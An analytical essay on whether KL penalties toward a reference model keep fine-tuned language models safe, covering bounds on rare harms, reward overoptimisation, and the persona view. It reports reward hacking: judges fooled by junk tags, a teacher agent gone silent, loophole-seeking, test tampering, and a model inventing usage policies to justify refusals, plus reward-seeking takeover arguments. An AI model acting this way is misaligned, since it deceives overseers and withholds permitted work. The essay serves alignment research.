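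Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, turn this into a simple formula. The terms a · ln a and (1 − a) · ln(1 − a) add up to at least −ln 2, and the remaining term in 1 − p is never negative. That leaves a · ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ D, or

a ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The formula depends on p, the probability of harm under the reference, only through its logarithm. When p is one in a million and the budget is one nat, the formula gives an upper limit of 12.3% on the policy's probability of harm, and solving the original inequality exactly gives 9.5%. A policy can reach the exact limit by doing the harmful thing 9.5% of the time and otherwise behaving just as the reference does when it is harmless.

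The table compares the exact limits with those for a quantilizer that has the same divergence from the reference. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q), so 4.6 nats corresponds to q = 1%.

| KL budget | Highest harm rate if p is one in a million | Highest harm rate if p is one in a billion | Quantilizer with the same divergence, p one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.0001% |
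| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.0001% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% | 0.0003% |
| 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% | 0.01% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Lowering the reference model's probability of harm from one in a million to one in a billion only reduces the maximum probability that one nat of divergence allows from 9.5% to 5.9%. A 1% quantilizer keeps a one-in-a-million harm at or below 0.01%. To guarantee the same limit through divergence alone, a developer would have to keep the total below about 0.0004 nats per response. Ziegler and colleagues' policies moved 6 and 10 nats from the reference, which would allow a one-in-a-million harm to reach 48% and 76%. A long chain of thought can easily reach 13.8 nats, enough for that harm to become certain.

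These are limits on what a policy could do, and a typical policy at ten nats has diverged in ways other than becoming harmful. But a safety argument based only on closeness has to cover the worst case. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty ensures that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy "remain very unlikely". This claim is too strong unless the divergence is very small or the base policy gives the outcomes zero probability.

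Averaging over prompts loosens the limit further. Training usually controls the mean divergence over its prompts, so a model can diverge by 13.8 nats on one prompt in 100 and not at all on the others while the mean stays at about 0.14 nats. A divergence of 13.8 nats is enough for a one-in-a-million harm to become certain on that prompt. The penalty also doesn't measure divergence on prompts outside the training set.

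KL divergence is still a better choice than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Moving 1% of the probability adds the same distance under this measure wherever it goes, so an optimiser moves it to whatever scores best. They prove that under a cap on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise expected reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. A cap of 1% therefore allows a 1% chance of a harm that was previously impossible, whereas the KL divergence of that change would be infinite. For harms that were already possible, the KL divergence needed to reach 1% increases only slowly with rarity: it is 0.08 nats from one in a million and 0.15 nats from one in a billion.

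### Whether a KL penalty amounts to quantilization

Some writers on AI safety have described the KL penalty as quantilization adopted by accident. This is closer to the truth for a penalty than for a hard KL budget, where the table shows it to be very inaccurate.

The best anchored policy multiplies the reference's probability of each output by exp(r/β)/Z. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Z is at least 1, so no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. A quantilizer with q = exp(−1/β) has the same cap. At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, and rare harms stay rare. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so a harm with a probability of one in a million could reach 2.2%. At β = 0.05 it is 485 million, and the same harm could reach 99.8%. The usual values of β, from 0.01 to 0.1, therefore correspond to a quantilizer with a very loose cap.

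Even this cap holds only under conditions that training often fails to meet. The reward must have an upper limit, but a learned reward model's scores may not have one, and very large errors in those scores cause separate problems. Training must also reach the optimum. Until it does, the policy has no cap on individual outputs, only the weaker limit set by its total divergence.

The reference model must also stay fixed, because resetting it lets small steps add up. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a robotics paper, shows how fast this can happen with bell-shaped distributions of equal width. If each step moves the centre by the same amount in the same direction, the divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.1 nats each therefore produce a divergence of 10 nats. For a harm that starts with a one-in-a-million probability,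 the upper limit on that probability rises from 1.2% after one step to 76% after ten.

A better defence of anchored training relies on the reward. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse RLVR under a simplified model in which each response follows one of a fixed set of paths, each with its own rates of success and safety. If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference, the anchored optimum is exactly as safe as the reference, because it reweights the paths by a function of their success, which is unrelated to their safety.

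This result holds for every positive β, so it depends little on the strength of the anchor. The anchor only ensures that the policy keeps the reference's proportions among outputs that succeed equally often. Harms stay rare because the reward is unrelated to them, which is plausibly the case for mathematics problems. The reward is related to harm when an agent is rewarded for freeing disk space and deleting the user's database is a quick way to free it.

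For cases without independence, Cho and colleagues bound the change in safety by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared ratio between the two policies' probabilities. This bound ignores how rare the harm was under the base model. For a 1% quantilizer it is 9.9, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Applying the same inequality directly to a harm with base probability p gives the square root of the product of p and the chi-squared divergence. For a one-in-a-million harm, that is about 1%, which is at least informative. In tests on 1,418 harmful prompts, Cho and colleagues found that RLVR on mathematics and code kept safety guardrails intact. That is good evidence about common refusals, but a few answers per prompt would not reveal a harm's probability rising from one in a million to one in 10,000.

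### When the reference only imitates people

So far we have taken the reference's rate of harm as given. Cohen and colleagues consider the case where the reference is a predictive model of trusted people, as a base model roughly is, and the harm is something those people would never do.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy close to the imitator need not be close to the people it imitates, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap can be infinite. Imitation training keeps KL(trusted policy ‖ imitator) small, which barely penalises an imitator for sometimes doing things that people never do. Suppose careful writers never insult users, but their imitator insults 1% of users. KL(writers ‖ imitator) is then only 0.01 nats. If a tuned policy is identical to the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but KL(tuned policy ‖ writers), the direction that matters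 for safety, is infinite.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that more data does not eliminate such additions for an ideal imitator, at least in new situations. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that weighs every computer program that could have produced the record of human behaviour so far. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and its weight falls when it predicts badly.

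The proof takes any program that predicts the people's behavior well and builds a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event E first happens, then pursues reward as well as it can. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can count against the longer one. If the switch takes Δ extra bits, the switching programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight.

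When E happens, the imitator assigns that much probability to reward-seeking behaviour. A tuned policy can then switch to this behaviour permanently while adding at most Δ bits, or 0.69 · Δ nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets how much reward to aim for, plus a small constant for the search procedure. If Δ is 30 bits, the switch adds at most 20.8 nats. A long chain of thought can accumulate 200 nats, which is enough for a Δ of 289 bits.

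The amount of human data does not appear in this bound on divergence. More data only makes the remaining unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A policy can also imitate people perfectly, using none of its allowed divergence, until a simple unprecedented event occurs, and then use all of it.

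The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within a modest budget. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that such a policy would be harmful, and support this with earlier arguments that an agent can best secure its reward by taking control of it. The theorem also concerns an imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which nobody can build. Language models may rule out strange behaviour either more firmly or less firmly than Solomonoff induction does, and only experiments can determine which.

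### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues ran one such experiment with the base model Mixtral-8x7B. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

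A fixed penalty per token did not work well because either the agent found a good strategy and the reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. The experiments therefore used a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode. Three agents were trained with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. One of the 10-nat agents was discarded because it had learned too little.

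The 20-nat agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing instead of encouraging the student. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Short turns also fit more replies, and so more rewards, into an episode. The agents even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in a few more. Most of their KL divergence from the base model came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, the base model predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost no KL. The 10-nat agents used nearly all their KL budget on going silent too, but could not always sustain it.

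Cohen and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. Each cell gives the share of comparisons each side won, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Judged to be | 20 nats v. base model | 10 nats v. base model | 20 nats v. 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 17.7% v. 82.3% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 4.0% v. 96.0% | 29.0% v. 71.0% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

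A larger divergence budget made the teacher's behavior both worse and simpler. Doubling the episode length to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the average divergence per token, but the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. A falling per-token average therefore doesn't show that a policy is returning to normal.

The connection to trusted people rests on an estimate. Ten nats correspond to odds of about one in 22,000 under the base model, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from real people than from the model of them. That seems likely, but nobody measured it, and internet text contains plenty of broken transcripts with empty turns. The experiment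 also doesn't test one step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best way to earn reward. It does show that once an agent has diverged from the base model to start a simple, unhelpful pattern, the base model can follow it, so continuing adds almost no further divergence.

### An imitator that leaves out what it is unsure of

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of models that best explain the human record and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. It therefore never takes an action to which one of those models gives zero probability.

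If the set of models is wide enough, it very likely includes the true model of the people. In that case, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the people. This is not guaranteed with an ordinary imitator. If the people would never do something, no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can do it.

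The lowest probabilities generally add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder to stop and ask a person for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare, though they may never end. The imitator has two larger drawbacks. First, nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to it for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest an ensemble of models as a possible start, but hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Second, they accept that staying close to human behaviour would limit how far a system could surpass people.

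The remedy also fixes only the step from people to imitator. If people do the harmful thing once in a million times, a policy with a KL divergence of one nat from them can still do it 9.5% of the time. The proposal therefore protects well against acts that trusted people never commit, but poorly against those they commit rarely, including accidents.

### Without the anchor, and with its sign reversed

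Unanchored training breaks the premise that the tuned policy stays near the reference, so closeness no longer limits how often harm occurs. Harm may still stay rare, depending on the reward. If the reward is unrelated to harm, training does not systematically increase it, although its frequency may drift because nothing fixes the proportions among equally rewarded outputs. If harmful outputs help earn reward, training will make them more common as long as the policy keeps sampling them.

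In practice, the difficulty of finding a one-in-a-million output may protect a model more than the objective does, since a run that never samples the output cannot reinforce it directly. But training can still make the output more likely indirectly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by changing a model's weights until it produces them far more often. The method needs no examples of the event, only a smoother signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. An ordinary reward could have the same effect by accident if it favours some common behaviour that makes the harm more likely.

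Reversed training gives a larger bonus to outputs that are rarer under the reference. Surprisal is 6.9 nats at one in a thousand and 13.8 at one in a million, so making a harm a thousand times rarer in this case doubles the bonus for producing it. Suppose a user asks for help with a scam, and the policy can either refuse, which earns one point, or comply, which earns none. With a distance reward of strength 0.1, the best policy refuses if the reference complies once in 100 times, because the bonus for complying is only 0.46. If the reference complies once in a million times, the bonus is 1.38 and the best policy complies every time. The best policy switches from refusing to complying when the reference's compliance rate falls below about one in 22,000, so a safer reference can lead to a more dangerous policy.

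Rewarding distance alone would be more likely to produce gibberish than dangerous help, so a developer would probably add a check for fluent, relevant text. The check removes the gibberish, but harmful compliance still passes and is among the remaining answers that the base model is least likely to give. A particular training run may never reach these high-reward harmful answers, but a safety case would have to show that by testing the run.

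In split training, the KL limit still applies to the prompts on which the developer penalises distance, with the same weaknesses as before. Where the developer rewards distance, moving away from the reference model can reduce harm if that model usually gives the harmful answer, and developers who use unlearning count on this. But if the reference model usually refuses, moving away from it makes compliance more likely. A small divergence on the penalised prompts is evidence only about similar prompts, and a set of ordinary questions contains few of the requests on which rare harms occur.

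## The argument that errors in the reward stay harmless

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses, most of which came from the reference model or a similar one, so its scores should be most accurate for responses like those. If an anchor keeps the policy producing such responses, a higher score should usually mean a better response, and the policy should seldom produce the strange text that the reward model badly overrates. The bound on rare harms helps only with overrated responses that are rare under the reference model, and not all of them are rare.

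### True reward rises and then falls

The evidence for this argument goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the labelling model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

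The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas fitted the true reward:

- picking the best of n samples: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. In the formula for best-of-n sampling, the true reward falls back to its starting level at four times the divergence at which it peaks. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats.

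So closeness to the base model matters, but it is less clear that the KL penalty does. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the proxy reward at any given divergence was higher but the true reward was the same. For the true reward, the penalty was equivalent to stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on training settings. They also point out that a well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. The curves show what ordinary training finds at each distance, not the limit of what a policy could do there.

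*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid overoptimization.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) revises earlier accounts of how far a policy can usefully move from the reference model. It treats the true reward of each response as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy K nats from the reference can then gain at most σ · √(2K). Separately, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, which limits the gain to σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond roughly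 ln(pM) nats, extra divergence brings little real improvement and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this threshold by only about 6.2 nats.

They tested the dependence on data by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and picking the best of up to 8,192 responses. The peak true reward closely followed the square root of ln M and clearly did not grow in proportion to M or the square root of M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well. They selected among samples instead of training a policy, and Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence for the same gain, so the budget in nats may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

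The same inequality also limits how much true reward can fall. If true reward is normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference can lose at most σ · √(2K) in mean true reward, however bad the proxy is. At one nat the limit is 1.4 standard deviations, which is a useful guarantee, but at ten nats it is 4.5, which would allow the policy's average output to be worse than almost anything the reference generates.

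### Errors with heavy tails

A small divergence can still allow an unlimited gain in proxy reward if the reward model's errors are occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and ask how quickly large values become rare under the reference. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise.

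Suppose a policy behaves like the reference, except that a fraction 10/t of its responses are overrated by at least t points. For any large t, this raises its average score by at least about ten points. The table gives the divergence from the reference that this requires, under two assumptions about how rare such errors are in the reference's responses.

| Size of error, t | How often the policy produces it | KL if the tail is 1/t³ (heavy) | KL if the tail is e^(−t) (light) |
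|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can exploit ever larger and rarer errors at ever smaller divergence. In the last row it behaves exactly like the reference 99.999% of the time, so it is hardly more useful than the reference despite the ten extra points. With the light tail, larger errors become rare so quickly that exploiting them doesn't reduce the divergence, and a policy needs a divergence of at least 7.6 nats to gain ten points. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any positive divergence, some policy has a higher average reward and a smaller divergence. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

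The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them, and a reward with an upper limit rules them out. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the utility of the best anchored policy grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. Weakening the anchor therefore improves the outcome in this case, so the safety comes from the error being independent and light-tailed, although the result is often read as showing that the anchor works.

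Independence is also doubtful. In a variant of an example from the paper, a reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large errors, in both directions, on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre responses it overrated, so pushing the score up never produces better than mediocre responses.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed or light-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and with Starling 7B-alpha, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for strings that Starling overrates. Llama gives the best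 string they found a log-probability of about −1,340, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models under that search. But light-tailed, independent errors would not produce the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the curves is that the errors aren't independent, and that whatever makes a response overrated also tends to make it worse.

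### Distance between situations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start by observing that designers choose a proxy because it tracks, under ordinary behaviour, what they want. In a traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting.

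They define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, and prove a lower limit on the true improvement. Measured in standard deviations, it is at least

(1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, which grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy favours rare outcomes. With a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores, keeping only the better-scoring half of the outcomes requires a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and guarantees a true gain of 0.40 standard deviations. Keeping the top tenth requires 2.3 nats and guarantees 0.50. Keeping the top hundredth requires 4.6 nats, and the formula allows a loss of 1.9 standard deviations. The formula states the original argument exactly, and its guarantee covers only modest distances from the base policy. Limiting the chi-squared divergence also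 rules out the policies in the heavy-tailed example, where it rises from about 10,000 to 100 million down the table while the KL divergence shrinks.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure this divergence over the states and actions that two policies encounter over time, while the usual penalty compares only their choices in a given state. Their clearest example is a simulated diabetes patient, where the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The true reward, in thousands of points, was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 for a policy trained with no penalty. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, while the best chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −47.6. Training on the true reward itself gave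 −43.4. Both penalty results use the strength that worked best, which a developer who cannot see the true reward would have to guess.

Penalizing the average KL divergence of the actions per step is part of the problem, because it lets the total over an episode grow with the episode's length. If the environment reacts the same way to the same actions, that total is an upper limit on how far the distribution of states can move. For a chatbot that answers once, distance in actions and distance in states are the same, so the change would matter most for agents that use tools or act over many turns.

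### Experiments that vary the penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes the cleanest recent comparison. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, with rewards from either an exact answer check or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judge. They compared no penalty, a KL penalty, and gradient regularisation, which steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when their weights change slightly. The rationale is that a sharp peak in the proxy reward is more likely to be an error than a real jump in quality. They measured accuracy on test problems.

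| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference. With the judge, it prevented a collapse in the larger model, whose accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without it. Models trained without the penalty fooled the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. In a separate test on general instructions, the KL penalty beat no penalty by 4 to 9 percentage points even though all the runs used early stopping, so it can help more than the results of Gao and colleagues suggest. Gradient regularisation did better still in these comparisons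 without measuring distance from the reference, so staying close to the reference was one way to keep the reward accurate, but not the best one here.

The penalty had much less effect in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). Liu, Mou and colleagues built simulated versions of real regulations as they stood before legislators or companies closed known loopholes, then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to score well under the written rules. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but across 32 such environments it found strategies matching 61% of the later fixes. For airline tickets, it recommended booking a cheaper flight that connects at the real destination, skipping the last leg, and taking only carry-on luggage, since a checked bag would continue to the final stop.

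On three high-stakes environments, the model found 70% of the loopholes without any defence. Lowering the sampling temperature reduced this to 57%, while a KL anchor barely changed it. One likely reason is that the untrained model could already produce many of the strategies, since sampling repeatedly from it recovered 54% of the fixes across the 32 environments. A policy with zero divergence from its reference would find many of the same loopholes, so no anchor to that reference can remove them. The defence results cover only three environments, and a language model simulated the consequences, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either limitation.

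### Phrasing and plans

Writers on AI safety forums disagree about whether such results are typical. Some argue that the KL penalty mostly constrains individual sentences. In their view, it prevents gibberish but has little effect on the model's plans, so the model can still write natural paragraphs that lead up to a blatant exploit. Others reply that keeping changes in action probabilities small makes bizarre solutions less likely, because training then mostly strengthens strategies the model has already used successfully.

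The arithmetic mostly supports the first view for long responses. Suppose the reference would choose some bad plan once in 1,000 times. A policy that always chooses it adds 6.9 nats of divergence when it makes that choice, and almost none afterwards if the reference would carry on in the same way. A harmless change of style that adds 0.1 nats per token adds 50 nats over 500 tokens. At β = 0.05, the bad plan reduces the reward by 0.35 points and the new style reduces it by 2.5. So the penalty does apply to plans, but its size depends on how unlikely each plan is under the reference, and a plan is often a single decision with a small penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, considers the limiting case, where two outputs are equally likely under the reference. The proxy alone then decides between them, and the penalty does not correct a mistaken ranking.

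Fluent text can also fool a capable judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge that reasons before it scores. The model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request violated, and then assess its own refusal as appropriate. This earned high scores from the much larger model that the team treated as the true standard. It also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark that used a third judge. The team trained without a KL penalty after finding that adding one didn't improve performance, so the result can't show that a strong penalty would have failed. But refusals and policy statements are ordinary text for an instruction-tuned model, so the KL penalty for producing them, measured against such a model, would probably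 have been small.

The penalty has therefore worked well against errors that only strange text, such as the brackets and HTML tags, can exploit, but poorly against errors that ordinary text can exploit. With better judges, a larger share of the errors can probably be exploited by ordinary text.

### Where a distance reward sends the policy

Suppose a learned reward model overrates by one point a response that the reference model gives once in a million times. An anchor with β = 0.1 subtracts 1.38 points from a policy that always produces this response, more than the one point the error adds, and the best anchored policy produces it about 2% of the time. Without the anchor, the policy gains the full point from the error, and training will exploit it if sampling ever produces the response. A distance reward of strength 0.1 adds another 1.38 points, so a policy that always produces the response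 receives 2.38 points more than it should.

The distance reward also makes such errors more common, because it favours improbable responses, which people have rarely compared. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the comparisons give no information about responses outside the labelled set, so a policy that moved entirely to unlabelled responses would gain nothing on average. Their model assumes that unlabelled responses are as good as the rest, but text to which a language model assigns extremely low probability is mostly gibberish, so the real result would be worse.

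Unanchored training with a learned reward can still be safe if the developer stops early, limits the sharpness of the reward or keeps collecting labels on the policy's latest responses. Under a distance reward, stopping early works against the objective, and the developer needs new labels because the policy keeps leaving the region the old ones cover. Split training also requires new labels wherever it rewards distance. Where it penalises distance, the argument is as strong as under an ordinary anchor.

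### Whether exact checkers need an anchor

Developers who drop the penalty in RLVR argue that these problems don't affect them, because their reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known one, not from a model that can fail on text unlike its training data. They are right about two of the problems. A pass-or-fail reward has an upper limit, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and the program checks answers as accurately in strange text as in ordinary text. The exact-check rows in the table above also support dropping the penalty.

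But an exact checker is accurate only about the property it tests. A program can pass a test suite by tampering with the tests, and bad reasoning can pass a final-answer check if it happens to reach the correct answer. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cites a benchmark of coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, which frontier models passed up to 76% of the time. The loopholes in simulated regulations have the same origin, since every strategy complied with the written rules.

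An anchor helps with this gap only if the reference seldom exploits it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this with a transformer small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer. They trained it on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. In theory, the anchored optimum keeps the share of wrong answers among accepted ones the same as in the reference, which here was 12.8%. In practice, training moved the share in both directions. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems taught the shared network to avoid that answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, with large differences between runs, and under GRPO it rose by 66 percentage points.

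In the first of these cases, a strong KL penalty of 0.3 brought the wrong answers back to the reference's level but cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulls the mix of accepted answers towards the reference's mix, which helps only if training without the penalty would have produced a worse mix. Repairing the checker can matter more. In another test, the researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. At the higher of two learning rates, accuracy was 38 points higher with the repair that removed the error shared by all problems than with the other repair.

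Reversing the anchor makes the gap worse even if the checker applies its test correctly to every answer. Suppose the reference model produces an honest solution 20% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time, and both pass. Any positive β keeps the honest solution 200 times as common as the exploit at the optimum. With β at zero, the objective scores them equally. If the developer keeps the anchor and adds a surprisal bonus twice as strong as it, the exploit becomes 200 times as common as the honest solution. Restricting the bonus to answers that pass the check doesn't help, because the exploit passes too.

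## The argument that the tuned model keeps the base model's character

A base model can continue text by many kinds of writers, from patient teachers to swindlers. If fine-tuning only makes some of these writers more likely, the tuned model should behave like one of them, and what people already know about such writers should help predict its behavior. The argument for this view starts from the best anchored policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by exp(r/β).

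### Fine-tuning as an update on evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the anchored optimum is the posterior, which is the prior updated on the evidence.

If the reward has an upper limit, the analogy is exact. Subtracting a constant so that no reward exceeds zero leaves the optimum unchanged. If outputs are then drawn from the reference model and each is accepted with probability exp(r/β), where r is the shifted reward, the accepted outputs have the same distribution as the anchored optimum. Anchored training therefore approximates sampling from the reference model and keeping only the outputs a judge accepts.

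The penalty coefficient β sets how strongly training updates the base model on the reward. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest using the logarithm of a probability as the reward, such as a person's estimate of the probability that an output has some property. At β = 1, training then weights each output's probability under the base model by that estimate, which is conditioning on the person's judgement in the ordinary sense. At β = 0.1, the weight is the tenth power of the estimate, as if ten independent judges all had to approve. With no penalty, the update is infinitely strong, which amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth.

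*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of states an agent passes through. The equivalence is exact only if the policy controls everything in the sequence. Otherwise, conditioning on success also makes lucky events more likely, and the agent cannot change how likely those events are.

The Bayesian paper goes further and attributes the success of RLHF to the divergence penalty, arguing that reinforcement learning degenerates without it. This fit the evidence in 2022, but developers have since trained many reasoning models without the penalty and avoided this degeneration. The paper also concedes that its account does not explain why reward in RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

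### From outputs to characters

The formula concerns outputs. To apply it to characters, treat the reference model as a mixture that picks a writer for each response and then writes as that writer would. Conditioning changes the mixture by a simple rule:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × average of exp(r/β) over what that character writes

If a sincere helper and someone pretending to be helpful would give the same answers to every training prompt, they earn the same reward, so the odds between them stay where the reference model put them. The rule also gives more weight to erratic characters, because it averages exponentials of the reward. At β = 0.1, a character who scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise gains 74 times as much weight as one who always scores 0.5.

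Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a model that predicts text under some condition, rather than an agent that pursues reward. They consider it plausible but uncertain. If it is true, developers can try to choose a safe condition, such as that careful people wrote the text, and avoid conditions under which the model predicts the output of a malign AI. Even then, a reward for helpfulness might select the condition "This is a very helpful AI" or the condition that the AI is only pretending to be helpful, because both would earn the same reward.

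They also describe two ways the argument could fail. A base model needs machinery for planning in order to predict people who plan, and training might keep that machinery while discarding the rest of the predictor. Or the right condition might be so complicated that a simple goal-seeking agent is easier to encode. They recommend a KL penalty or some continued pretraining to keep the general predictor intact. They suspect that stopping training early works about as well as an explicit penalty, though the Bayesian theorem doesn't cover early stopping.

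In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to current assistants. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They conclude that dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, so people can reason about it much as they reason about human behaviour. They also conclude that internal features that represent deception by characters in books should be active when the Assistant deceives, so researchers can use ordinary text to build detectors.

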